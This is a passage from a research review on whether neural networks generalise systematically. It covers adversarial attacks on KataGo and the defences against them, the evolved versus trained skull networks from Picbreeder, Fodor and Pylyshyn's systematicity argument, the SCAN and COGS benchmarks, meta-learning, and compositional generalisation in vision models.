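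The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which found a strategy that was harder to block. It induces KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it before KataGo defends it. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. Human experts can use the same strategy to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

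KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two of their own by training new attackers (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). For one of their defences, they alternated between improving the attacker and improving KataGo for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They wanted to know whether building from small neighbourhoods explained the blindness to large rings.

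| Network under attack | Defence | Visits per move | Ring attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that included newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
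| Retrained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | New architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI. The rows do not form a trend, because the researchers trained different attackers against different networks. But the defences clearly made KataGo harder to beat without making it safe. Another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. This trick worked less well against deeper search.

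The defended networks learned a narrow defence. After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo could beat all the attackers it had practised against, but it still lost to attacks that used rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, and was trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the practice gave some protection against unfamiliar attacks when KataGo searched longer.

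These results strongly support Chollet's point about measurement. KataGo was superhuman at Go, the game it had trained on, but still lacked a concept that amateurs pick up easily. The results are much weaker evidence that optimisation reduces generality. Tseng and colleagues note that Go has no fundamental trade-off between playing well on average and resisting attacks, and nothing in the experiments suggests that a less optimised KataGo would have understood rings better. Since the convolutional design has been ruled out as the cause, they suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may seldom explore positions that both sides misjudge.

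If that is right, KataGo needs more varied opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of strategies, or finding attacks more efficiently, since finding them took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. These methods all still optimise an objective. A single objective can also produce many skills, as it does in language models. Most of their training minimises the error in predicting the next word, but predicting varied text draws on arithmetic, grammar and much else.

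### Two skulls

The claim that a fixed objective damages a network's internal structure rests largely on a comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025). The paper's term "representational optimism" means the belief that good internal structure comes automatically with good performance.

The comparison uses pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each picture was generated by a small network that received the position of a pixel and returned its colour. The site showed a user 15 pictures, the user picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT altered their networks to produce the next 15. NEAT starts with small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. Users had no target and could continue from pictures that others had published, and one line of descent led to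 a picture of a skull.

These networks are unusually easy to inspect because their only inputs are pixel positions. One picture shows everything a network can do, and a similar picture can show how any single neuron responds. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps of gradient descent on the squared error over all 65,536 pixels, its image looked the same as the original.

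The networks are very different inside. The evolved network has left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull do not match until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways and nearly always breaks the symmetry. They found the same contrast in a butterfly and an apple. A single weight in the evolved apple swings the stem around the top of the fruit, whereas many weights in its trained copy alter the stem, body and colour together.

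They call the trained copy's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because it handles one idea, such as the pattern shared by both sides of the skull, through several disconnected mechanisms. It is entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, as they would in an image generator that could not change a person's hair colour without changing the foliage behind them. The ideal is a "unified factored representation", which has one mechanism for each idea and keeps separate ideas apart. This matters for systematic generalisation because a network with one mechanism for "twice" can apply it to a new verb, while a network with a different mechanism for each verb cannot.

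Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained copy could be orderly in a way that single neurons do not reveal, since a meaningful feature can be spread over several of them. They looked for such combinations with a standard statistical method, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained copy still looked disordered, unlike the evolved network. Training a network with only the common ReLU units gave disordered results too. The researchers chose which weight changes to illustrate, but published the full set.

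### Is the fixed objective to blame?

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything resembled a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent optimised directly for the target, with nothing to make it establish symmetry first. They cite a 2011 experiment as evidence that the target matters more than the algorithm. In that experiment, NEAT evolved networks to reproduce Picbreeder images as explicit goals, and these networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

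This evidence is suggestive, but a larger network is not necessarily fractured, and the skull comparison changes several things at once. Picbreeder's users probably favoured symmetrical pictures because people find them attractive. Starting with small networks, as NEAT does, may also help, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. All three test pictures came from Picbreeder, so the researchers knew that an orderly network existed for each, which is not true of pictures in general.

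Later work has produced more orderly networks without giving up the fixed objective. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's pattern of connections, reset its other weights and trained it by gradient descent, which produced a network that was partly symmetrical inside. They also repeatedly removed near-duplicate neurons from fully connected networks and retrained what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetrical patterns.

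Do and colleagues measured order by changing each weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Networks from the new method scored above zero, while networks cut to the same size by three standard pruning methods scored zero. The score peaked at a number of layers that varied by picture, and it dropped quickly with more or fewer. The measure is crude, because a weight that has almost no effect on the picture also passes the test. Even so, the networks' internal order varied with their wiring and depth while their target stayed fixed.

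The most direct follow-up comes partly from the hypothesis's own proponents. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a paper that Stanley and Lehman co-wrote, add a second term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

A small second network, called a "unified factored organizer", compresses the main network's internal activity into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is low when that activity is regular, and λ sets the weight given to this error. The second network learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best, so that it does not adapt to the irregular parts.

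With the extra term, gradient descent produced butterfly networks whose neurons were visibly more symmetrical, although the results depended on the random seed and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Symmetry in a picture is partly a matter of taste, so the researchers also tested the method on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems and had to solve the rest. Ordinarily it learns the training half in under 1,000 steps but gets almost none of the others right for tens of thousands more, and then improves rapidly. This delayed success is called "grokking".

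With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the typical run reached 99% on the held-out problems after 98,000 steps. The best version of the extra term cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the extra term cut the number of steps from 1,255,000 to 11,000, but two of the eight runs with it failed to reach 99%. With another version of the term, seven of the eight failed. The extra term also makes each step take more computation, because it requires running a second network. A second network with fixed random weights sometimes cut the 98,000 steps to 33,000, so part of the benefit may come from any pressure to compress.

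All eight of the slow runs, which used the ordinary loss and no weight decay, eventually reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out problems. Those problems were a random half, so this was an easier test than "jump twice", but the result shows that gradient descent on a fixed objective can find a rule that covers new combinations.

Sheppard and colleagues themselves conclude that improving internal structure may not require giving up gradient descent. They describe ordinary losses as underspecified because they reward a network for fitting the data but not for doing so in a regular way. Their position is close to Henning's, since both would replace a poor objective with a better one. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) turns compositional structure into a reward, which an evolutionary search for images succeeded in increasing. However, the reward applies to the images,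 so a higher reward does not show that the networks producing them are orderly inside.

### From one picture to a large model

The skulls show that two networks can give the same answers and still differ greatly inside, so a perfect score cannot establish that a network is well organised. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point in causal terms, stating that two networks may match on all observed data and still predict different effects from changing something in the world.

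The experiment does not show that the disorder causes errors on new inputs. Every pixel position was in the training data, and the two networks' outputs differed only when the researchers altered their weights. A car's perception system has to process new scenes with its weights unchanged. Kumar and colleagues treat the picture as a metaphor for everything a language model knows, but the skull network was trained on only one symmetrical object, whereas a language model is trained on many sums that follow the same rules of arithmetic. They accept that training on enough skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once and reuse it, and leave this for future experiments.

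Their evidence from large models is suggestive but limited. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right for every kind of object. The improvement could mean that separate mechanisms had merged into one, or that more training had covered the gaps between them, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but made mistakes when doing the same with words, again in three attempts each.

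*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) also gives a reason to expect tidier structure in transformers. When the world consists of independent parts, a network needs far fewer dimensions to represent each part separately than to represent them all jointly. For five parts that need three numbers each, a joint representation takes 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, while separate ones take only 5 × 2 = 10. This saving depends on the parts being independent, and the features of a road scene often are not.

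Sheppard and colleagues cite findings on both sides. Researchers have found regular geometric structures inside language models for counting, colours and the days of the week. But GPT-5's ability to follow instructions fell by 18.3% when prompts were changed in ways that did not affect their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and sparsely covered ones in fragments. If they are right, fragmented representations will be most common where training data are thinnest, which is also where corner cases occur.

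## Can neural networks recombine the parts they have learned?

Doubts about recombination are older than deep learning. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that neural networks could not be models of the human mind, because nothing about a network ensures that it will handle new arrangements of familiar parts. Researchers spent the next three decades testing small networks, with mixed results. They have had standard tests since 2017. Networks that failed these tests badly after ordinary training have passed some of them after training on more varied data or with a different objective.

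### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book, where each entry can be learned without the others. A traveller could memorise "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary can also be learned one item at a time, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer", but grammar can't.

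Their explanation is that sentences have parts. If a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, then the noun phrases "John" and "the girl" and the verb "loves" make four sentences, including "the girl loves the girl". Anyone who has mastered the pattern understands all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must share their parts. They expected the same of animals, and were prepared to bet that few could learn to pick a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not one of a triangle larger than a square.

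A symbol system that can represent "John loves the girl" can also represent "the girl loves John". It stores "John", "loves" and "the girl" as separate items, and its rules still apply when "John" and "the girl" swap places. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss, a single unit can stand for a whole proposition, so a designer can include a unit for the first sentence without including one for the second. Such a network might infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that someone could choose to build only systematic networks. They reply that a theory of the mind has to identify a mechanism that makes minds systematic, and that symbol processing is the only one known.

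McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge as a dilemma. A network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by building a symbol system out of neurons is not an alternative to symbolic theories. The second half of the dilemma matters to psychologists but hardly at all to engineers, who need a car's network to recombine road users and road layouts correctly, whether or not it does so by implementing a symbol system.

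Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. One is that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. For example, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) recounts how Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 that symbolic structures can be encoded as lists of numbers without losing information. However, a network that can hold a symbolic structure will not necessarily learn to use it. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) names several other models from those years and notes that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

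The other reply is that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. They themselves make an exception for idioms, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help anyone understand "the man kicked the bucket". Finding out how far people fall short beyond idioms requires giving people and networks the same task.

### Turning commands into actions

SCAN, the set of commands that Lake and Baroni used for their "jump" experiment, is a simplified language that leaves out nearly everything except recombination. It has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 commands, and each command translates into only one sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left and jump. "Jump opposite left" means turn left twice and then jump, and "jump around left" means turn left and jump, four times over. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a command, "and" joins two commands in order, and "after" joins them in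 reverse. "Jump opposite left after walk around left" therefore means turn left and walk, four times over, then turn left twice and jump.

The researchers tested recurrent networks, which were then the standard design for translation. One network reads the command a word at a time and condenses it into a list of numbers, and a second network uses that list to produce the actions one at a time. The researchers tried 180 configurations and trained each five times. The table gives the average accuracy of the best configuration in each test.

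| Commands held back from training | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every command that needs 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| Every combination containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every combination containing "jump" | 1.2% |
| Combinations containing "jump", except 8 | 38.3% |
| Combinations containing "jump", except 16 | 77.8% |
| Combinations containing "jump", except 32 | 88.4% |

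The success on random commands did not depend on a large training set. One configuration scored about 93% after training on 4% of the commands, and 54% after training on 2%. However, even the 2% sample contained every command without "and" or "after" that appeared in the test, eight times on average, so the network mostly had to join familiar commands.

The networks had trained on every command that needs up to 22 actions. They did much worse on commands that needed more, although these contained no new words or rules. They failed partly because they stopped too early. Telling the best network how many actions to produce raised its score from 20.8% to 60.2%.

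The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is the most informative result. Both commands appeared only on their own in training. But the action of turning left also occurs in the answers to "walk left", "run around left" and many other commands, so the network had plenty of evidence about how it combines with other actions. The jumping action occurred only in the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni compared the lists of numbers that the network produced for different commands, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The closest command to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump".

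Lake and Baroni concede that this test may be too opaque for a network, since nothing in the training data indicates that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added a few combinations to the training data. With thirty-two, accuracy reached 88.4%. This is good generalisation, but accuracy rose gradually, which doesn't look like the discovery of a rule. Even the successful networks made strange errors. One typical network in the "turn left" test translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

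A small translation experiment suggests that the problem was not limited to SCAN. After training that included 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, a network correctly translated only one of eight other sentences containing "daxy". It translated all eight correctly with "tired", a word that appeared in 80 different constructions in its training data.

Later work made high scores on SCAN harder to interpret. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, explain that simple modelling tricks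 can be enough for a good score. They also suspect that the random test requires only Hadley's weak systematicity, because almost every word has appeared in almost every position in training.

### New words and new sentence structures

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, uses sentences much closer to ordinary English. A network has to translate each sentence into a logical formula that records who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula describes an eating event with the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The transformers in the original tests scored 96 to 99% on sentences like those in training and 16 to 35% on new combinations, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026).

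Most of the tests put a familiar word in a new position. "Hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training, and then as an object in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog." Others put a type of phrase in a new position. The training sentences include "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but none has a phrase like "on the plate" in its subject, so "The pizza in the oven burned" has a new structure. Networks did much worse on new structures than on new uses of words, and many researchers concluded that transformers are inherently bad at structure.

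Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, blame the training data instead. COGS contains hundreds of nouns but very few ways of building a noun phrase, so a network gets far more practice at exchanging words than at exchanging structures. They made over a hundred versions of SCAN, as well as versions of COGS with more grammatical variety, such as adjectives, plurals and more tenses. Adding more ways of building noun phrases improved results on the pizza sentences. Across the experiments, this kind of variety was as closely related to success with new structures as to success with new words.

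The notation also affected the scores. ReCOGS, a revised version of the benchmark, keeps the meaning of the formulas but removes irrelevant symbols and weakens an accidental link between a word's position and its variable number. The same models did much better on new structures in this version. Vegner and colleagues conclude that we can learn little from a score on the original COGS about whether a model is systematic. This seems right for the low scores on structure, since a network may have combined the phrases correctly but made mistakes in the notation.

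Some researchers object that the pizza test is unfair. Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a definition in 2019 under which fair training data must show every operation applied to every type of input that operation will have to handle. Moisio and colleagues consider this too strict, and for perception systems it clearly is, because nobody can promise that a car's training data will show every type of object in every position on the road.

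### Practising recombination

In their first SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested that networks might discover general rules if their objective required them to succeed in new environments. They tested this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a method they call "meta-learning for compositionality". Meta-learning means training a network on many small learning problems so that it becomes better at learning.

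Each problem, or episode, begins with a computer program generating a small grammar at random. Four invented words stand for one coloured circle each, and three others are functions that repeat or rearrange the circles. The program uses the grammar to produce 14 study examples with answers, and ten queries that recombine the same words. The network receives the study examples together with a query and has to produce the circles. Training adjusts its weights to bring the answer closer to the correct one, and the next episode uses a different grammar. The objective is

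min over θ of the average over grammars g of ℓ(f_θ(S_g, x), y)

where S_g is the set of study examples for grammar g, x is a query and y is its answer. This is the familiar recipe of minimising an average loss, but the average now runs over 100,000 small languages. A word that means "red" in one episode may mean "repeat three times" in the next, so memorising its meaning does not lower the loss. The network has to infer each meaning from the study examples and combine it with the others. It was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

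Lake and Baroni then tested the network and 25 people on a grammar the network had not trained on. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Dax fep" means red three times, "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "dax kiki lug" means blue, red, because "kiki" reverses the order. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" should therefore produce blue, green, red, green.

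People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. Their mistakes followed patterns, and in about a quarter of them people translated each word into a single circle, as if a function such as "fep" were just another colour. This is some evidence that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought, although most answers followed the rules.

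The network from the best of ten training runs answered every query correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers instead drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on longer answers, close to the human figures. This resemblance is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately attached typical human mistakes to a fifth of the training queries. The perfect score is better evidence that the network could recombine what it had learned. The same architecture, trained in the usual way on the 14 study examples, scored 0% in all ten runs, even though the researchers used the test results to choose the best point to stop each run.

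Fourteen examples are very few for ordinary training, so SCAN and COGS allow a fairer comparison. For these benchmarks, the researchers made new episodes by swapping the meanings of words in the existing training data. In one episode "jump" might mean walk, and in another it might mean look. In the test, the words had their original meanings, and a study example gave the basic meaning of "jump".

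| Test | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new combinations with "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "opposite right" | 0.00% | 99.94% |
| COGS, familiar structures with new uses of words | 93.92% | 99.13% |

These figures are strong evidence against the claim that optimising an objective prevents systematic generalisation. Both columns come from transformers trained by gradient descent on a fixed loss, and the main difference is that one objective rewarded recombination. However, the researchers helped the network by choosing which words could exchange meanings. This choice supplied information that the original "jump" test withholds, that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "look". Lake and Baroni suggest that a learner could plausibly work out such classes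 from how words are distributed, but this network did not have to.

The method also failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences and on the new sentence structures in COGS. Exchanging words gives a network practice with new words but not with longer answers or new structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when the new problem resembles the practice problems, but does not automatically extend to kinds of generalisation the network has not practised. Similarly, KataGo's defences worked against the attacks it had trained on but much less well against variations.

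*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) objects more generally that such networks may never be generalising outside their training distribution, and so may not explain how people do it. Lake and Baroni can reply that people also practise. Children do not start out with an adult's ability to combine functions, and mathematics and logic take years of schooling. They admit, though, that no child learns by working through thousands of artificial grammars. The practical difficulty for engineers is that they can train a network to handle a kind of novelty once they have thought of it, but many corner cases are of kinds that nobody has thought of.

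### More data, more variety

Early experiments with larger datasets and models were discouraging. *-CFQ* (2020) enlarged a benchmark that requires networks to turn questions into database queries, and found that new combinations remained a challenge at every training size, although more data kept helping. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study of language models already trained on large amounts of text. After further training on a recombination task, the larger models generally did no better than the smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did better when the examples were placed in the prompt instead, but smaller models with the further training still beat them.

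Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, got better results by controlling which combinations the training data contained. Each task is a small mathematical function, built by adding a few modules from a fixed set. The network receives an input and a description of the task, and must compute the function's output. Choosing 3 modules out of 16 allows 560 combinations, and choosing 6 out of 32 allows more than 900,000, even before varying how strongly each module counts. The researchers kept some combinations out of the training data and tested the network on them.

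The experiments used multilayer perceptrons, the simplest type of deep network, with no components designed for combining parts. With enough training tasks and a large enough network, they generalised almost perfectly. In one set of experiments, each task combined three of 16 modules. The score on unseen combinations was 1.00, where 1 is perfect, when the network was given either a list of the modules or a sentence naming them. The score was 0.97 when the network had to infer the task from examples. The number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

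Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family, to within an error ε, with a number of neurons on the order of

1/√ε + M

where M is the number of modules. Memorising every combination would take a network that grows exponentially. As the number of combinations increases, the rule therefore becomes by far the simpler solution, and the simplicity bias that draws networks towards grass instead of cows may here draw them towards the rule. The proof only shows that a compact solution exists, and whether gradient descent is certain to find it remains an open question. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) gives a reason for caution. It proves that, for another family of datasets, gradient descent does not lead networks without separate modules to the systematic solution, even though they could represent it.

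The choice of training combinations mattered as much as their number. Generalisation suffered when one group of modules appeared only with each other. Redhardt and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable for these tasks, because several different sets of modules then fit the training data equally well. SCAN's "jump" test comes close to this situation, since "jump" never appears with any other word in training. The training data do not determine how "jump" combines with other words, and a person assumes it works like other verbs. Some modules could be much more common than others without harm, but accuracy dropped noticeably on combinations that included a module that was rare in training, which is a problem for the long tail, where rare parts are normal.

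Other experiments also suggest that variety helps. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned a third of the commands that could be formed from 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, and then carried out 85.1% of the rest. When it learned a third of the commands from 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, it carried out only 29% of the rest. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training commands, 16 instead of 60, so variety is not the only possible explanation. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* separates the effects of variety and data volume more carefully in experiments on images, and also credits variety more than volume.

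Variety in the training data may help partly by reducing the overlap between a network's internal features. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) trained networks on between 4% and 80% of SCAN's commands while keeping the total number of training examples at 100,000. Networks trained on fewer distinct commands did worse on new combinations, and their features overlapped more. The overlap also predicted, significantly better than chance, which combinations a given network was likely to get wrong. A developer could use such a measure to look for weak spots before collecting any test examples.

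Large language models have had far more varied training than any of these networks. Moisio and colleagues report from a 2025 study that models first trained on ordinary text have no trouble with the pizza sentences. The study attributes this to the structure having appeared in that earlier training, so the sentences test new words in a familiar structure. Most tests of large models may have the same problem, because outsiders seldom know what was in the training data.

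Some evidence still suggests that neural networks can recombine what they have learned. Griffiths and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2019 model GPT-2, in which about 67% of the generated sentences had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence. Later models can write a proof that there are infinitely many primes in the style of Shakespeare, a combination that probably did not occur in their training data. In 2023 Lake and Baroni still regarded systematicity as a challenge for GPT-4, or at least an open question. Two years later, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, which Lake co-wrote, described the gap between networks and people as smaller than ever, but noted that models remained sensitive to small changes in wording.

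### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Nearly all of these tests measure behaviour. Vegner and colleagues agree with Goodale and Mascarenhas that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was not about behaviour, and they take it to be about representations. A network behaves systematically if it gives the right answers to new combinations. It has systematic representations if it encodes the parts in a reusable form and computes its answers from them. Psychologists have long known that one can occur without the other. Some animals seemed to understand the difference between "same" and "different", until further experiments showed that they were responding to the amount of variety in a set of items.

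A transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan shows the same problem. It predicted the next turn very well, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from its predictions included roads that do not and could not exist. Forcing the model to take detours sharply reduced the share of valid routes it produced. An ordinary test of its predictions would have missed this weakness, because drivers seldom took such detours in the data.

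Researchers often look for representations with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. Redhardt and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify the modules of a task in networks that generalised well, and much less accurately in networks that did not. When the input itself lists the modules, every network starts with that information, but those that fail to generalise lose it in their deeper layers. The researchers found a similar but looser relationship in image generators.

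A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer whose activity contained all the variables it needed for a recombination task, but which still failed on new combinations. It succeeded once researchers added a second network that took those variables as input, so what it had lacked was a mechanism for applying them. A developer who saw only the low score might have collected more data to teach the network something it already encoded.

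There is also positive evidence. Researchers have found patterns of activity in large language models that bind each object in a sentence to its properties. They have also extracted patterns that correspond to an operation, such as giving a word's opposite, and inserted them into unrelated prompts, which made the model perform the operation. This is good evidence of reusable parts, since changing the activity changes the behaviour. But Vegner and colleagues consider the evidence mixed overall, and they note that the binding experiment did not test whether the objects could swap roles, as John and the girl do.

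### What remains of the case for symbols

Griffiths and colleagues think that networks have undermined the old argument for symbols, but that symbols are still relevant. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the process it uses to solve it. Aerodynamics explains what any flying thing has to achieve, while feathers and muscles explain how a bird achieves it. Grammar and logic may similarly describe the problem a speaker has to solve, even if the process in the speaker's head, or in a transformer, only approximates them.

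On this view, systematic behaviour is no longer enough to show that a mind runs on symbols, because networks without built-in symbols can produce much of the same behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this argument, which is that networks have shown these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems generated, such as human language, computer code and mathematics. A trained network may also end up implementing a symbol system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted. Settling this would require a much better understanding of what happens inside the networks.

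Another difference is that large language models train on trillions of words, whereas a person learns a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million. Models trained on only that much text are much less capable. Lake and Baroni suspected from the start that neural networks need so much data partly because they lack systematicity, since a learner that knows the rule for "twice" needs only one example of a new verb to combine the two.

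Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a mechanism that ensures systematicity. The experiments suggest that training on sufficiently varied combinations is a partial answer, but such training, unlike a symbol system, can leave gaps. Researchers have traced how one language model predicts the last word of a sentence in which two named people go shopping and one hands the other a drink. A group of components suppresses the repeated name and copies the other one. The copying hardly depends on which names appear, but the group as a whole stops working after small changes to the sentence's grammar.

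## Does more data make vision models reliable on unfamiliar images?

A network receives a command such as "jump twice" already divided into words, but a vision model has to learn to separate the colour from the object in a photograph of a red mug, as well as to recombine such parts. Developers have mostly relied on larger image collections to teach both skills. Larger collections help a good deal when they add variety, but very little when the new images are similar to the existing ones.

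### Training on some pairs and testing on the rest

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* tests recombination with a grid of n colours and n shapes, which gives n² possible pairs. Each colour and each shape appears in k pairs during training, and the researchers test the network on the remaining pairs. With three colours, three shapes and k = 2, the network trains on six pairs and must then name the colour and shape of objects that show the other three. The training set contains many pictures of each training pair that differ in other ways, such as position or background.

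In tests of this size, ResNet-50 classified familiar pairs almost perfectly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs fell by 27 to 95%. On coloured handwritten digits, for example, accuracy at recognising the digit fell by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell much less, by 3 to 17%. The network may have used the easier attribute as a shortcut to the harder one. The researchers made the test generous by using the test scores to choose the best point in training. Replacing ResNet-50 with a transformer did not help.

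They then added more pictures of the same pairs. With three values of each attribute and k = 1, they increased the training set from 7,500 pictures to 30,000, and on some datasets to 120,000. Accuracy on unseen pairs was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. If every red object in the training data is a square and every square is red, nothing in the data shows which label refers to colour and which to shape, and more red squares would not change that. The experiment shows that more pictures cannot replace missing combinations, but it is weak evidence about how well networks use the combinations they do get.

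Adding new combinations worked much better. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose when the researchers used more colours and shapes, even with the total number of pictures fixed, and when they raised k.

| Share of possible pairs in training | What the network's features contain | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Neither attribute is reliably recoverable | About chance |
| 25 to 75% | Both attributes are recoverable | 60 to 80% |
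| 75 to 100% | Both are recoverable and combine by simple addition | Above 90% on most datasets |

The bottom row suggests that collecting enough pairs will be difficult. LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned web images, lacks most of the adjective–noun pairs the researchers looked for. Even pairs that are possible, such as "melted apple", are rare or absent.

### Representations that add up

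A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation. In the most successful networks, these lists came close to following a simple rule:

r(red square) = r(red) + r(square)

If this holds exactly, the representation of a red circle equals that of a red square, minus that of a blue square, plus that of a blue circle. A classifier can then handle a red circle without having trained on one. The paper proves that two training pairs per value are enough, provided that the lists for different values are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 pairs would let the classifier handle the other 80. However, the networks trained from scratch developed this structure only after training on most of the pairs.

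Models trained on large collections already have some of it. The researchers tested CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. With two pairs per value, the better model named at least one attribute in each dataset with over 90% accuracy. CLIP was better at colours and DINOv2 at shapes, but neither was consistently close to perfect.

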